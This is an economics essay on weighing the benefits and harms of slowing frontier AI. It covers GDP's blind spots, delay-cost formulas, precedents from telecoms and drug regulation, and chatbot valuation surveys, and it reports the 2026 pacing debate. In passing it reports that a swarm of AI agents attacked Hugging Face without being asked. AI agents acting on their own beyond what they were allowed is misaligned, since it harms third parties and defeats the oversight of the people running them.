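# Unmeasured benefits and harms in cost-benefit judgments about slowing advanced AI

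## What economic statistics measure and what a decision to slow AI needs

A cost-benefit analysis of slowing advanced AI compares what people would lose if more capable systems arrived later with what they would gain from the extra time, mainly a lower risk of serious harm. Estimates of the loss often start from economic statistics, especially gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services produced in a country in a given period. GDP is a poor guide to the value of new, free and fast-improving goods, and to many kinds of harm. How much these weaknesses should change a judgment about AI depends on what the statistics are for and how an analyst uses them.

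Suppose a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit spends twenty minutes using the free version of a chatbot to work out her rights and draft a letter. She would have paid up to $40 for the same help, but her session adds nothing directly to household consumption in GDP, because national accountants record transactions and none took place. According to a United Nations guidance note, household consumption of free, advertising-supported products is "not visible" under the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics.

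The money that funds a free service is counted elsewhere in the accounts. If a soap maker buys advertising slots next to the chatbot's answers, it recovers the cost in the price of soap, and the accounts show consumption of soap. According to a companion note from the United Nations, commercial television is treated this way, and free digital services presumably would be too. The chatbot company's purchases of servers count as investment. But the accounts have no entry for the service the tenant received.

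### Output, prices and productivity

Nominal GDP values each year's output at that year's prices, so it rises when people produce more and also when prices go up. To separate the two, statisticians divide nominal GDP by a price index called a deflator, and they call the result real GDP. For small changes, real growth is roughly nominal growth minus inflation, so an error in the deflator's inflation rate causes an error of about the same size in real growth, in the opposite direction.

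Suppose an economy produces only bread and AI subscriptions. The next year, both prices are 5% higher and the quantities are the same, but each subscription does 40% more useful work. One statistician counts subscriptions, while another counts the work they do, in units of what one subscription did in the first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2, counting subscriptions | Year 2, counting work done |
|---|---|---|---|
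| Bread | 450 at $2.00 | 450 at $2.10 | 450 at $2.10 |
| AI | 10 at $10.00 | 10 at $10.50 | 14 at $7.50 |
| Nominal GDP | $1,000 | $1,050 | $1,050 |
| Real GDP, year 1 prices | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,040 |
| Deflator | 100 | 105 | 101 |
| Real growth | | 0% | 4% |

Both statisticians agree on the $1,050. If the subscriptions did improve by 40%, the statistician who counts subscriptions has overstated inflation by about four percentage points and understated growth by four. But if they improved by only 10%, true growth would be 1%, and the statistician who assumed 40% would have overstated growth by three points.

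The size of the error depends on the good's share of spending. In this example, AI accounts for 10% of spending, so the error is 10% of 40%, or four percentage points. A free service accounts for 0% of household spending, so correcting its price index won't add it to real GDP until someone assigns it a value.

Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter, in which users exchange attention and personal data for content. They value the content at its production cost. Adding all such content, from television to chatbots, to the US accounts raises nominal GDP growth over 2015–2025 by only 0.03 percentage point a year but real growth by 0.15. The effect on real growth is larger because digital content relies on computers, whose prices have fallen for decades, so the same dollars represent more and more content. The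 result therefore depends on the accuracy of the price indexes, and the economists call their estimates preliminary and their price assumptions strong.

Productivity figures inherit the same problem. Labour productivity is real output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output growth not explained by growth in measured labour and capital:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's cost share × labour growth) − (capital's cost share × capital growth)

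TFP growth is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital, so a modest error in output growth can be a large error relative to TFP growth. If output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 2%, and labour makes up 60% of costs and capital 40%, TFP growth is 3 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 1.6%. If the output deflator overstates inflation by one point, measured output growth drops to 2% and measured TFP growth to 0.6%, less than half its true value.

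### Output and welfare

Even with a perfect price deflator, output would not fully measure how well off people are, partly because it leaves out consumer surplus, the value users get from a good beyond what they pay for it.

Suppose five people would pay at most $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 for a month of a chatbot. These valuations form a demand curve. At a price of $50 there is one customer, at $40 there are two, and so on. At $20, four people subscribe. They spend $80, and their surplus is $30 + $20 + $10 + $0 = $60. Then the company makes the service free, and all five use it. Recorded consumption falls from $80 to zero, but surplus rises to $150, leaving users $90 better off.

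The gain to society, though, is only the $10 that the fifth person gets, less the cost of serving that person. The other $80 is revenue that the company has lost and its customers now keep. Surplus figures for free services can also mislead if nobody asks who bears the cost.

Brink News' *How Do You Capture the Economic Value of Free Digital Services* describes a similar change in the encyclopedia business. Families used to spend hundreds of dollars on printed volumes and now read Wikipedia for free.

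None of this is a fault in GDP as a measure of production. Simon Kuznets, the economist behind the early US national income estimates, warned in 1934 that one could scarcely infer a nation's welfare from such a figure. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* cites his warning and adds that a free good enters the accounts at a price of zero and hence a value of zero. National accountants deliberately exclude most services that households produce for themselves, such as cooking and childcare, and *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) puts the extra value of free digital services in the same category. On this view, the tenant produced her own letter, using her time and a borrowed tool. Nakamura and colleagues likewise set welfare aside, and value content at cost to keep their figures comparable with the rest of GDP.

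Cost-benefit analysis instead values a benefit by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get it, or willingness to accept (WTA), the least money a person would take to give up something they already have. The tenant might pay $40 for the chatbot's help but, once used to it, want at least $60 to give it up. WTA suits a policy that takes away an existing tool. For a system that does not exist yet, an analyst would more naturally ask what people would pay to have it sooner. For harms, the analyst asks what people would pay to avoid a risk or what they would demand for bearing it. A well-known weakness of the method is that willingness to pay rises with income, so the same sum can stand for a trivial convenience to one person and a real sacrifice to another.

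An analyst who had good answers to these questions could ignore GDP. Adding GDP to them would count some benefits twice, because the $50 a person would pay for a $20 subscription already includes the $20 that GDP counts. Errors in GDP matter to the decision in two situations. The first is when someone uses GDP to measure benefits, for example by reasoning that AI will add 1% to output, so a year's delay costs 1% of output.

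The other case is when a forecast relies on past GDP. Coyle (2025), in *Measuring AI's economic impact*, notes that digital technologies nearly doubled US productivity growth in the late 1990s, to 2.5%, and that some studies expect a similar lift from AI. A forecast based on this analogy carries over whatever the statisticians of the 1990s missed.

### Pause, pacing and safety investment in 2026

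The decision is whether to slow frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, which a handful of companies build. A slowdown could be a pause, which would halt development for a period, or pacing, which would limit how fast capabilities advance. Safety investment is the money, compute and staff devoted to reducing AI risk, and a company can make it with or without a slowdown. All three had prominent advocates by the autumn of 2026.

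In July, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,386 signatures. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to.

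Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each company, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

Within nine hours, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed him, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman made a cost-benefit claim, writing that safety measures "have significant costs" and that pacing "will be well worth this cost". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) contrasts those remarks with objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg argued that liability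 already gives every lab a reason to move only as fast as it safely can, and Huang argued that market forces make new laws unnecessary. If they are right, a compulsory slowdown gives up benefits and adds little safety that companies would not have supplied anyway.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, argued that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He has put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That is less than the year or two he hopes for, so the larger benefit seems to depend on China's cooperation.

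On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and halt development of the most advanced AI systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

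In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because of AI's "great benefits", and outlined a law on pacing instead. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

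OpenAI's leaders called the same day for shared limits on how far AI is allowed to surpass people. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" and replied that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but makers of small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that in the eleven weeks since the first essay there had been a voluntary agreement at the White House but no new laws.

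Other critics thought Amodei was too timid. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small will take many years. The group wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

Anthropic meanwhile acted on its own. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. It began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work, on top of dozens it had already moved, and promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after training. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists these steps together,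 but they would count differently in a cost-benefit analysis. The staff moves are safety investment. The release pause keeps already-built models from customers without directly slowing research. The pretraining delay may slow research, but only slightly. Lifland reports a median estimate that a six-week delay at Anthropic puts off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because other research carries on. Lifland's group thinks the model behind this figure gives slightly low estimates. Even so, the length of an announced delay is a poor guide to how long people will wait for the benefits.

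### Missed benefits and missed harms

An analyst who relies on GDP to value such a delay can go wrong in two directions. She may miss benefits, like the tenant's letter, and then she will think a slowdown gives up less than it does. Or she may miss harms, such as a loss of privacy or the distress of a fraud victim, and then she will think it gives up more than it does, since slowing AI postpones its harms along with its benefits. Some harms even push measured output up, because household spending on protection against them counts as consumption. Written out, for any period:

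net benefit of AI = benefit seen in GDP + missed benefits − missed harms

The two errors are in opposite directions, but they do not necessarily cancel out, and evidence that one is large does not show how large the other is. A future catastrophe is a separate matter, because even flawless accounts for 2026 would not include an event that has not happened.

Both errors can occur in a single chatbot session. Suppose the chatbot misread the tenancy law, and the tenant, pleased with her letter, lost a day in court because of the mistake. She got some help she would have paid for and suffered a harm she would have paid to avoid, but household consumption in GDP is the same as if she had never used the chatbot.

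## Defining what a slowdown would give up

If every frontier developer stopped work tomorrow, the tenant could still use her chatbot to draft another letter next week. When a slowdown leaves existing models in use, people lose only the extra benefit that better models would have brought, during the delay and perhaps afterwards. To estimate that loss, an analyst compares two forecasts of future benefits, one with the slowdown and one without. Economists call the forecast without the policy the counterfactual.

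### The cost of delay

Let B(t) be the benefit in year t of frontier progress made after today, if there is no slowdown. It includes benefits that GDP misses and is net of everyday harms such as fraud. It excludes the value of today's models, and it excludes the risk of catastrophe, which belongs on the other side of the comparison. If a slowdown moves the whole path D years later, people in year t get only what they would otherwise have had in year t − D. The present value of what they lose is:

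cost of delay = Σ [B(t) − B(t − D)] / (1 + r)^t

The sum runs over all future years, and B is zero for any year before the path begins. The discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which the analyst marks down later benefits.

The formula fits a gain that arrives late but otherwise unchanged. If the slowdown also changes the shape of the path, the analyst has to replace B(t − D) with a separate forecast. Take a case where frontier progress would bring $10 billion of benefits next year, $20 billion the year after and $30 billion in every later year. A one-year halt could turn out in several ways:

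| Yearly benefit, $ billions | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| Gain postponed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Gain catches up | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Part of gain lost for good | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

If the gain is only postponed, people lose $30 billion, of which only $10 billion falls in the year of the halt. Before discounting, the loss from a one-year delay equals one year of benefits at their eventual level, which may be far above today's. At a 5% discount rate, the $30 billion loss falls to about $27 billion.

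If a slowdown only postpones a gain, the cost of delay simplifies to V × [1 − 1/(1 + r)^D], where V is the present value of the whole path without a slowdown. Here V is about $572 billion, and a year's delay costs 4.8% of it. So a person can consistently believe that future AI is immensely valuable and that a year's delay gives up only a small fraction of that value, though that fraction may still be a lot of money.

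A gain that society postpones can be a total loss for some people. If a better model would lead to a cure for a fatal disease, and the cure comes a year late, the patients who die in the meantime lose the whole benefit, while later patients are no worse off. The formula includes this loss as long as B counts each life in the year the cure would have saved it.

In the bottom row of the table, the benefits never return to the path they would have followed, which could happen if research teams broke up or temporary rules became permanent. The $10 billion gap recurs every year, and its present value is $200 billion, about seven times the cost of the postponed gain. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position "seems like a blunder". But if a company or country loses its position, the world may still get the benefits from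 a competitor.

Progress might also catch up. Chips keep improving and ideas keep accumulating while training is stopped, so developers may move faster when they resume. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the reverse effect among the arguments against slowing down, that speeding up now might force progress to be slower later. In the table, catching up halves the loss. But dangerous capabilities would catch up too, which would use up some of the time the slowdown was meant to provide. An analyst can't assume a quick recovery for the benefits and a full year's delay for the dangers.

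### Frontier progress and diffusion

AI becomes more useful through frontier progress, which produces more capable models, and through diffusion, which is the spread and improved use of existing models. A halt to frontier training directly stops frontier progress, but diffusion can continue.

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, a September forum post, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) describes a world in which a leading model's weights (its trained parameters) are public and frontier training has stopped or slowed heavily. Each team can still fine-tune the model, using perhaps a hundredth of its original training compute per year. People can also improve the software around it, build new workflows and company structures, and run data centres more efficiently. Guthmann asks how much lower growth in GDP and in capabilities would be over one year, five years and longer, and remarks on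 the lack of great analysis of the question.

One answer is that most of the near-term benefit would continue during a slowdown. A company that buys access to a model still has to find uses for it, connect it to its records, retrain staff and decide who checks the output. If an economy can absorb new technology only at a certain rate, and AI is already advancing faster than that, better models add little until users catch up.

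A slower frontier might even help adoption. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. A hospital that spends a year testing a model for reading scans may have to repeat much of the work when the supplier replaces it. If hospitals expect a replacement every few months, some will put off starting. But some firms may be holding off because today's models aren't good enough, and a slowdown would make them wait longer.

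Slowing research could also free computing power for customers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and shift compute away from making models more capable. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, meaning a runaway acceleration as AI builds better AI.

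Under a policy like this, existing models would do more work during the slowdown than they would without it. The analyst should subtract the value of that extra work from the cost of delay. The extra work would be worth a lot if customers were short of compute, and not much if they already had as much as they wanted.

The counterargument is that many uses are impossible until models improve. If a job has twenty steps and one mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job correctly 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A company that needs an 80% success rate can't use the weaker model, however it reorganises its work. A modest technical improvement can therefore make a new line of business possible.

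Better use of the old model could close part of that gap. If checking software caught and fixed half of the model's mistakes, the model's success rate per step would rise to 97.5%, and it would finish 60% of jobs correctly. Fixing four-fifths of the mistakes would bring it level with the better model. But checking is only practical where someone can recognise a mistake, which is fairly easy in a program with good tests and much harder in a novel scientific argument.

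Some opponents of a pause compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. They expect AI to eventually drive most innovation, so they think stopping it would hold back most other technologies too. The comparison is more persuasive for a long pause than a short one. In the first few months, people would still have many untried uses for existing models. After ten years, they would have exhausted many of the easy ones, and more of the remaining benefit would depend on models that nobody had been allowed to build. This is a good reason to ask for separate estimates for one-year and five-year pauses, as Guthmann does.

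What a slowdown would give up also depends on the rule that imposes it. A limit on AI chips would make existing models more expensive to run and would slow the training of robots, which often practise in simulation. A pause on releases would give up benefits that were about to arrive. Leicht complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. There is no single set of losses to estimate until someone specifies the mechanism.

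### Precedents in trade, telephones and medicine

Economists have tried to estimate what people lose when new goods arrive late or never. Paul Romer's work on trade shows why the loss can be so large. A tax that slightly raises the price of an existing good deters only the purchases buyers barely valued, but a tax that keeps the good from appearing also deprives them of the purchases they would have valued most.

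Romer (1994), in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions*, models a developing country that imports many kinds of equipment. Before selling there, each foreign supplier must pay a fixed cost, for example to set up a parts and repair network for its front-end loaders. The government puts a tariff at rate τ on imports. If the tariff is a surprise, the suppliers have already paid to enter, so they stay, and the country loses a share τ² of its national income. If suppliers expect the tariff, some never enter, and the loss is 2τ − 2τ³ + τ⁴.

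With a 10% tariff, the country loses 1% of its income when the range of goods is fixed and 19.8% when goods can fail to appear. With a 25% tariff, the losses are 6.25% and about 47%. Romer presented this as an example, not a general proof. He thought he had made demand too sensitive to price, which overstates both losses. But he ignored the way some goods make others more useful, which could understate the loss from missing goods. He also left out the possibility that foreign firms would avoid the tariff by building factories there.

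The model also includes no goods that hurt anyone, so keeping one out never prevents a harm. Goods stay out for as long as the tariff lasts, so Romer's result applies poorly to a short pause after which the same products arrive. It is more relevant to lasting rules that add to the fixed cost of entering a market. David Sacks makes this kind of argument when he complains that makers of small custom models could not absorb the cost of Amodei's proposed rules.

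Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, studied actual delays. AT&T asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, for permission to offer voice messaging in 1981. The FCC refused to let it run the service as part of its ordinary telephone network, and the court order that broke up AT&T then barred the new local phone companies from offering it. They introduced it in 1990. Hausman puts the delay at about ten years in one passage and five to seven in another.

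He used prices and subscriptions in eighteen states to estimate how demand responds to price, and from that estimated a consumer surplus of $1.27 billion a year at 1994 levels of use. The range was $480 million to $2.1 billion, depending on the assumed shape of the demand curve. Since an earlier service would probably have cost more, he also tried a price 50% higher and found that consumers would still have lost about $1.1 billion in 1988 alone.

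The delay of cellular telephones caused a far larger loss. The technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983 because the FCC could not decide whether to license AT&T, its rivals or both. Scandinavia and Japan already had service, using equipment that AT&T's laboratories had invented. Hausman estimated that cellular service was worth $24 billion to $50 billion a year to consumers by 1994. He put the loss from not having it in 1983 at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars, assuming a price 50% higher than in 1994, or $16.7 billion if he also halved demand to allow for cruder phones. He estimated that the whole delay cost close to $100 billion.

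The economist Ariel Pakes, who commented on the paper when it was published, distrusted its statistical method because it depends on demand at prices nobody had observed, but he found the lower estimates believable. He wrote that it was hard to imagine that the businessperson who most valued a cell phone valued it at less than $100 a month. He also pointed out that this kind of analysis works only after a product has been introduced. A regulator needs the figure beforehand, when forecasts can be very poor. In the early 1980s AT&T predicted about a million cellular subscribers by 1999, but there were 42 million by the end of 1996.

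Gregory Rosston, then deputy chief economist at the FCC, thought the assumed price was much too low. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so service in the 1970s might have been a luxury for very few people. Earlier approval might also have created a monopoly, since the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the airwaves to one operator. He suggested that the FCC may have withheld permission for voice messaging in order to push the telephone companies into opening their networks to competitors, and the delay would have had some benefit if that worked.

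Hausman did check one harm that worried the FCC, which was that AT&T might subsidise voice messaging from its regulated services. He put the potential loss at under $100,000, against a gain of over $1 billion. But consumer surplus covers only what a service is worth to its users, so it leaves out harm to others, such as people injured by drivers on the phone. Hausman also chose two great successes. Regulators who delay a hundred new services will delay some failures too, so the average loss will be smaller.

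American cellular service partly caught up after its delay. Chips kept getting cheaper while the FCC deliberated, so service began with better equipment than it would have had a decade earlier. Customers lost years of use, but by 1996 they may have been close to where they would have been without the delay. Frontier AI could recover in a similar way if chips and software kept improving during a pause, though it would recover less if those improvements depended on frontier AI.

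With medicines, the delay was meant to prevent harm. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In a 1973 assessment of the law, the Chicago economist Sam Peltzman counted about 42 new chemical entities (drugs containing a compound not previously sold) a year in 1951–62 and 16 a year in 1963–70.

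Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* describes how Peltzman estimated the effects of the 1962 drug law. Peltzman reasoned that if drug companies had been fooling doctors before the law, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned how well it worked. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later, so he concluded that patients had not been wasting much on useless drugs. He estimated that the law saved about $100 million a year by reducing waste, but cost $300–400 million through fewer new drugs and less information about them, and $50 million through weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

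The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that important ones had kept appearing at a steady rate. Peltzman's statistics had allowed for the earlier decline, and he objected that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. At a Senate hearing, critics said that sales did not prove medical value, because doctors often prescribe badly. This is a serious objection to his method, since doctors who never discover that a drug is useless will keep prescribing it.

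Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that Peltzman name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman, who was not a pharmacologist, declined. Part of the loss was in drugs that no one had developed, so no one could name them. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found useful medicines that only the British could get. One was practolol, a heart drug that some people with asthma tolerated better than the American alternative. Its maker later withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes, so its absence from the United States had also prevented some harm.

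Peltzman's net figure does not include the value of preventing another thalidomide disaster. He considered safety separately, weighing occasional disasters against delays to major cures, and his conclusions were speculative. He thought the law had not yet made drugs much safer or held up any extraordinary advance, but that it went too far in avoiding risk. The FDA objected that it could not put a dollar value on a human life, yet still asserted that the benefits of regulation outweighed the costs. An estimate of what delaying AI would give up has a similar limit, because the analyst must estimate separately how much danger the delay removes.

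### Common errors

An estimate of what an AI slowdown gives up can go wrong in several ways:

- Using the total value of today's chatbots as the yearly cost of a pause. If users get $100 billion a year from models that remain available, the $100 billion is in both forecasts and cancels out.
- Using the announced length of a policy as D. If one training run waits while other research continues, capabilities may slip by much less than the announced delay.
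- Treating a postponed gain as a lost one. For a one-year delay at a 5% discount rate, this overstates the cost 21 times.
- Counting only the year of the pause. In the postponed case in the table, this misses two-thirds of the loss.
- Valuing an early product as if it were a mature one. A phone that costs $2,600 does not bring the benefits of one that costs $250.
- Judging all delayed products by the successful ones.
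- Counting everyday harms twice. An analyst who has already subtracted AI-enabled fraud from B should not add the fraud that a slowdown postpones to the slowdown's benefits.

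## Valuing new and free AI services

To estimate what better AI would be worth each year, an analyst has to value products that have no price history and often no price. Economists mainly do this by inferring the value from what people buy at different prices, or by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the product.

### Reservation prices

A price index compares what goods cost in two periods. A good that did not exist in the earlier period has no earlier price to compare, so statisticians usually wait until it is established before tracking its price. The index therefore leaves out whatever buyers gained when the good first appeared, an error economists call new goods bias.

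In 1940, the British economist John Hicks proposed treating a missing good as if it had been on sale at a price just high enough that nobody bought it, which economists now call its reservation price. When the good appears, its price in effect falls from the reservation price to the market price, and a price index can record that fall like any other.

Suppose that in a town of 100 households, the number that subscribe to a chatbot is 100 − 2P, where P is the monthly price in dollars. At $50 nobody subscribes, so $50 is the reservation price. The company launches at $20, and 60 households subscribe and spend $1,200 a month. Their consumer surplus is the triangle between the demand curve and the price:

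½ × ($50 − $20) × 60 = $900 a month

If the town's households spend $60,000 a month in total, the chatbot has made them better off by about 1.5% of their spending. A correct cost-of-living index would fall by about that much. An index that first includes the chatbot a month after launch, at $20, shows no change.

For a straight demand curve, the general formula is:

surplus = ½ × spending on the good × (reservation price ÷ market price − 1)

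The gain therefore depends on how steep the demand curve is. If good substitutes existed and the reservation price were only $30, the same 60 subscribers would gain $300 instead of $900. Nobody observes the reservation price directly, so economists have to estimate it by extending the demand curve to prices that no seller has charged.

### Cereal, cell phones and light

*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applied Hicks's rule to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a cereal that General Mills launched in 1989. The company already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios, so it was unclear whether a third kind added anything. Hausman used supermarket sales data from several cities to estimate how much cereal people buy, which type they choose, and which brand within that type.

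The new cereal sold for $3.48 on average, and its estimated reservation price was $7.14. The surplus came to $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents per American. General Mills could also charge slightly more for its other Cheerios, since some customers who left them would now switch to the new brand. Accounting for those higher prices reduced the gain to $66.8 million a year.

The estimate was sensitive to the shape of the demand curve. When Hausman extended the curve as a straight line from the actual price, the reservation price fell to between $5.55 and $5.94. A popular formula that treats all cereals as equally close substitutes made the reservation price infinite and tripled the surplus. He rejected that formula because Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios are more like Honey-Nut Cheerios than like Shredded Wheat.

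He then extended the result to the whole cereal industry. Brands less than ten years old made up about a quarter of sales. He reasoned that if each had a reservation price of twice its actual price, the cereal part of the US consumer price index (CPI) was about 25% too high, or 20% after allowing for General Mills' pricing power.

This rule of thumb seems to give too high an estimate. It counts the whole fall from the reservation price as a gain on every box, although most buyers would have stopped buying before the price doubled. With a straight demand curve, the same assumptions give an error of 12.5%. Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios were also unusually successful, with about 1.6% of the market. More than 95 of the roughly 190 brands introduced between 1980 and 1992 had already disappeared.

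In a comment published alongside Hausman's chapter, the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan objected instead to how Hausman had estimated the slope of the main demand curve. He accepted that the curve was flexible enough not to force the result.

To learn how buyers respond to price, Hausman needed price changes that weren't caused by demand. When a brand's price moved in several cities at once, he assumed that a change in costs was the cause. Bresnahan replied that a national advertising campaign could also move prices in many cities at once. It would raise demand everywhere, so shops would charge more and people would keep buying. Buyers would then look less sensitive to price than they are, making the estimated demand curve too steep and the estimated surplus too large.

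Bresnahan also criticised the assumption that Kellogg and other rivals would leave their prices unchanged. Competitors typically cut prices when a new product arrives, which would benefit consumers. In *Measurement of Consumer Welfare*, a lecture for economists, Nevo (2012) said that most of the profession found Hausman's cereal estimates too high, and asked whether they really were.

Cell phones are a clearer case because they were far less like anything already on sale. The CPI was not due to include them until 1998 or 1999, about fifteen years after American service began. The official index showed telecommunications prices rising by 1.02% a year from 1988. Hausman's *Cellular Telephone, New Products and the CPI* found that they fell by 1.28% a year when cellular service was included. This implies that the index was biased upward by 2.3 percentage points a year, an estimate Hausman later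 lowered to between 0.8 and 1.9 points.

Hausman had found the late approval of these same phones very costly. By the end of 1996, customers were spending about $24 billion a year on cellular service, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward*. Even the lower of Hausman's two estimates of consumer surplus for 1994 was as large as that.

Over longer periods, a series of new goods can make a price index almost meaningless. The economist William Nordhaus studied the price of light, which people have obtained from candles, oil lamps, gas and electric bulbs. A traditional index tracks each product's price but misses much of the saving when people switch from one to the next. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since about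 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

He also calculated how long people had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a bright household bulb gives in 40 minutes. Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his figures as 5.4 hours of work in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900, and less than half a second in 1992.

An error of that size in one good can still have little effect on the whole economy's statistics. A factor of 900 to 1,600 over two centuries is a little under 4% a year. Spending on light has been about 0.7% of GDP for 300 years, according to Scientific American's *Lower Cost Lighting May Not Lower Cost*. At that share, the error would raise measured inflation by less than 0.03 percentage point a year.

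### GDP-B

Hausman's method needs a product whose price varies, but a chatbot usually costs the same in every city, and most people use it for free. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) instead ask users directly how much they value a product. GDP-B is a measure of growth that adds the benefits (the "B") of new and free goods to GDP.

In the simpler version, the analyst estimates how much money would leave users as well off without the free good, adds it to nominal GDP, and adjusts for inflation as usual:

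GDP-B in year 1 ÷ GDP-B in year 0 = [(GDP₁ + m₁) ÷ (GDP₀ + m₀)] ÷ (1 + inflation)

Here m is the total compensation users would need to go without the good, and it is zero before the good exists. This version does not require a reservation price. Users' answers should already account for the time and personal data they give up, since they would get those back if they stopped using the good.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues tested the method on Facebook and described the experiment in a 2022 conference version of *GDP-B*. They offered each of 2,885 American users a sum between $1 and $1,000 to give up Facebook for a month. One participant in 200 would have their choice carried out with real money, and the researchers checked whether anyone they paid had logged in.

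The median user wanted about $42 to give up the service for a month, or $506 a year. Across 202 million users, that came to $102 billion in 2017. Including this value raises annual growth between 2003 and 2017 by about 0.05 percentage points.

A fuller version of GDP-B adds the gain from the fall in price below the reservation price, but estimates of that price vary widely. Hausman's cereal result, in which the reservation price was about double the actual price, would imply a reservation price for Facebook of $780 a year in 2003 dollars. A straight line through most of the survey answers gives $2,152, and a line that includes the lowest and highest offers gives $8,126. The economists preferred $2,152, which adds 0.11 point a year to growth, while the highest figure would add 0.37. More than a fifth of users refused $1,000 for a single month, so the experiment never got close to a price at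 which everyone would give up Facebook.

The economists argue that without such a measure, GDP can fall while people become better off. If people stop buying $200 cameras because phones now include one at no extra charge, each person is $200 better off, but real GDP falls unless statisticians count the phone as a better product.

### The 2025 and 2026 chatbot surveys

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for chatbots in *What is Generative AI Worth?* They surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and screened out anyone who had never used generative AI.

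Each person answered a single question about money. Would they give up AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, for a certain sum? A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The economists then fitted a logit curve, an S-shaped curve for yes-or-no choices, to the answers:

share who accept $p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

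The values of α and β are those that best fit the answers. The median willingness to accept, the sum that half of users would take, was about $11 in March 2026.

To find the mean, the economists added up the share of users who would refuse to give up a chatbot for each whole-dollar amount from zero to $500. If 30% would refuse $100, the hundredth dollar adds 30 cents to the mean, because only those users value the chatbot that highly. The total was $124.50 a month. Subscribers who give up a chatbot also save the fee, so this figure should be the value left after paying for the service.

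The last step is a multiplication:

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 | 205.80 million | 206.29 million |
| Share using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
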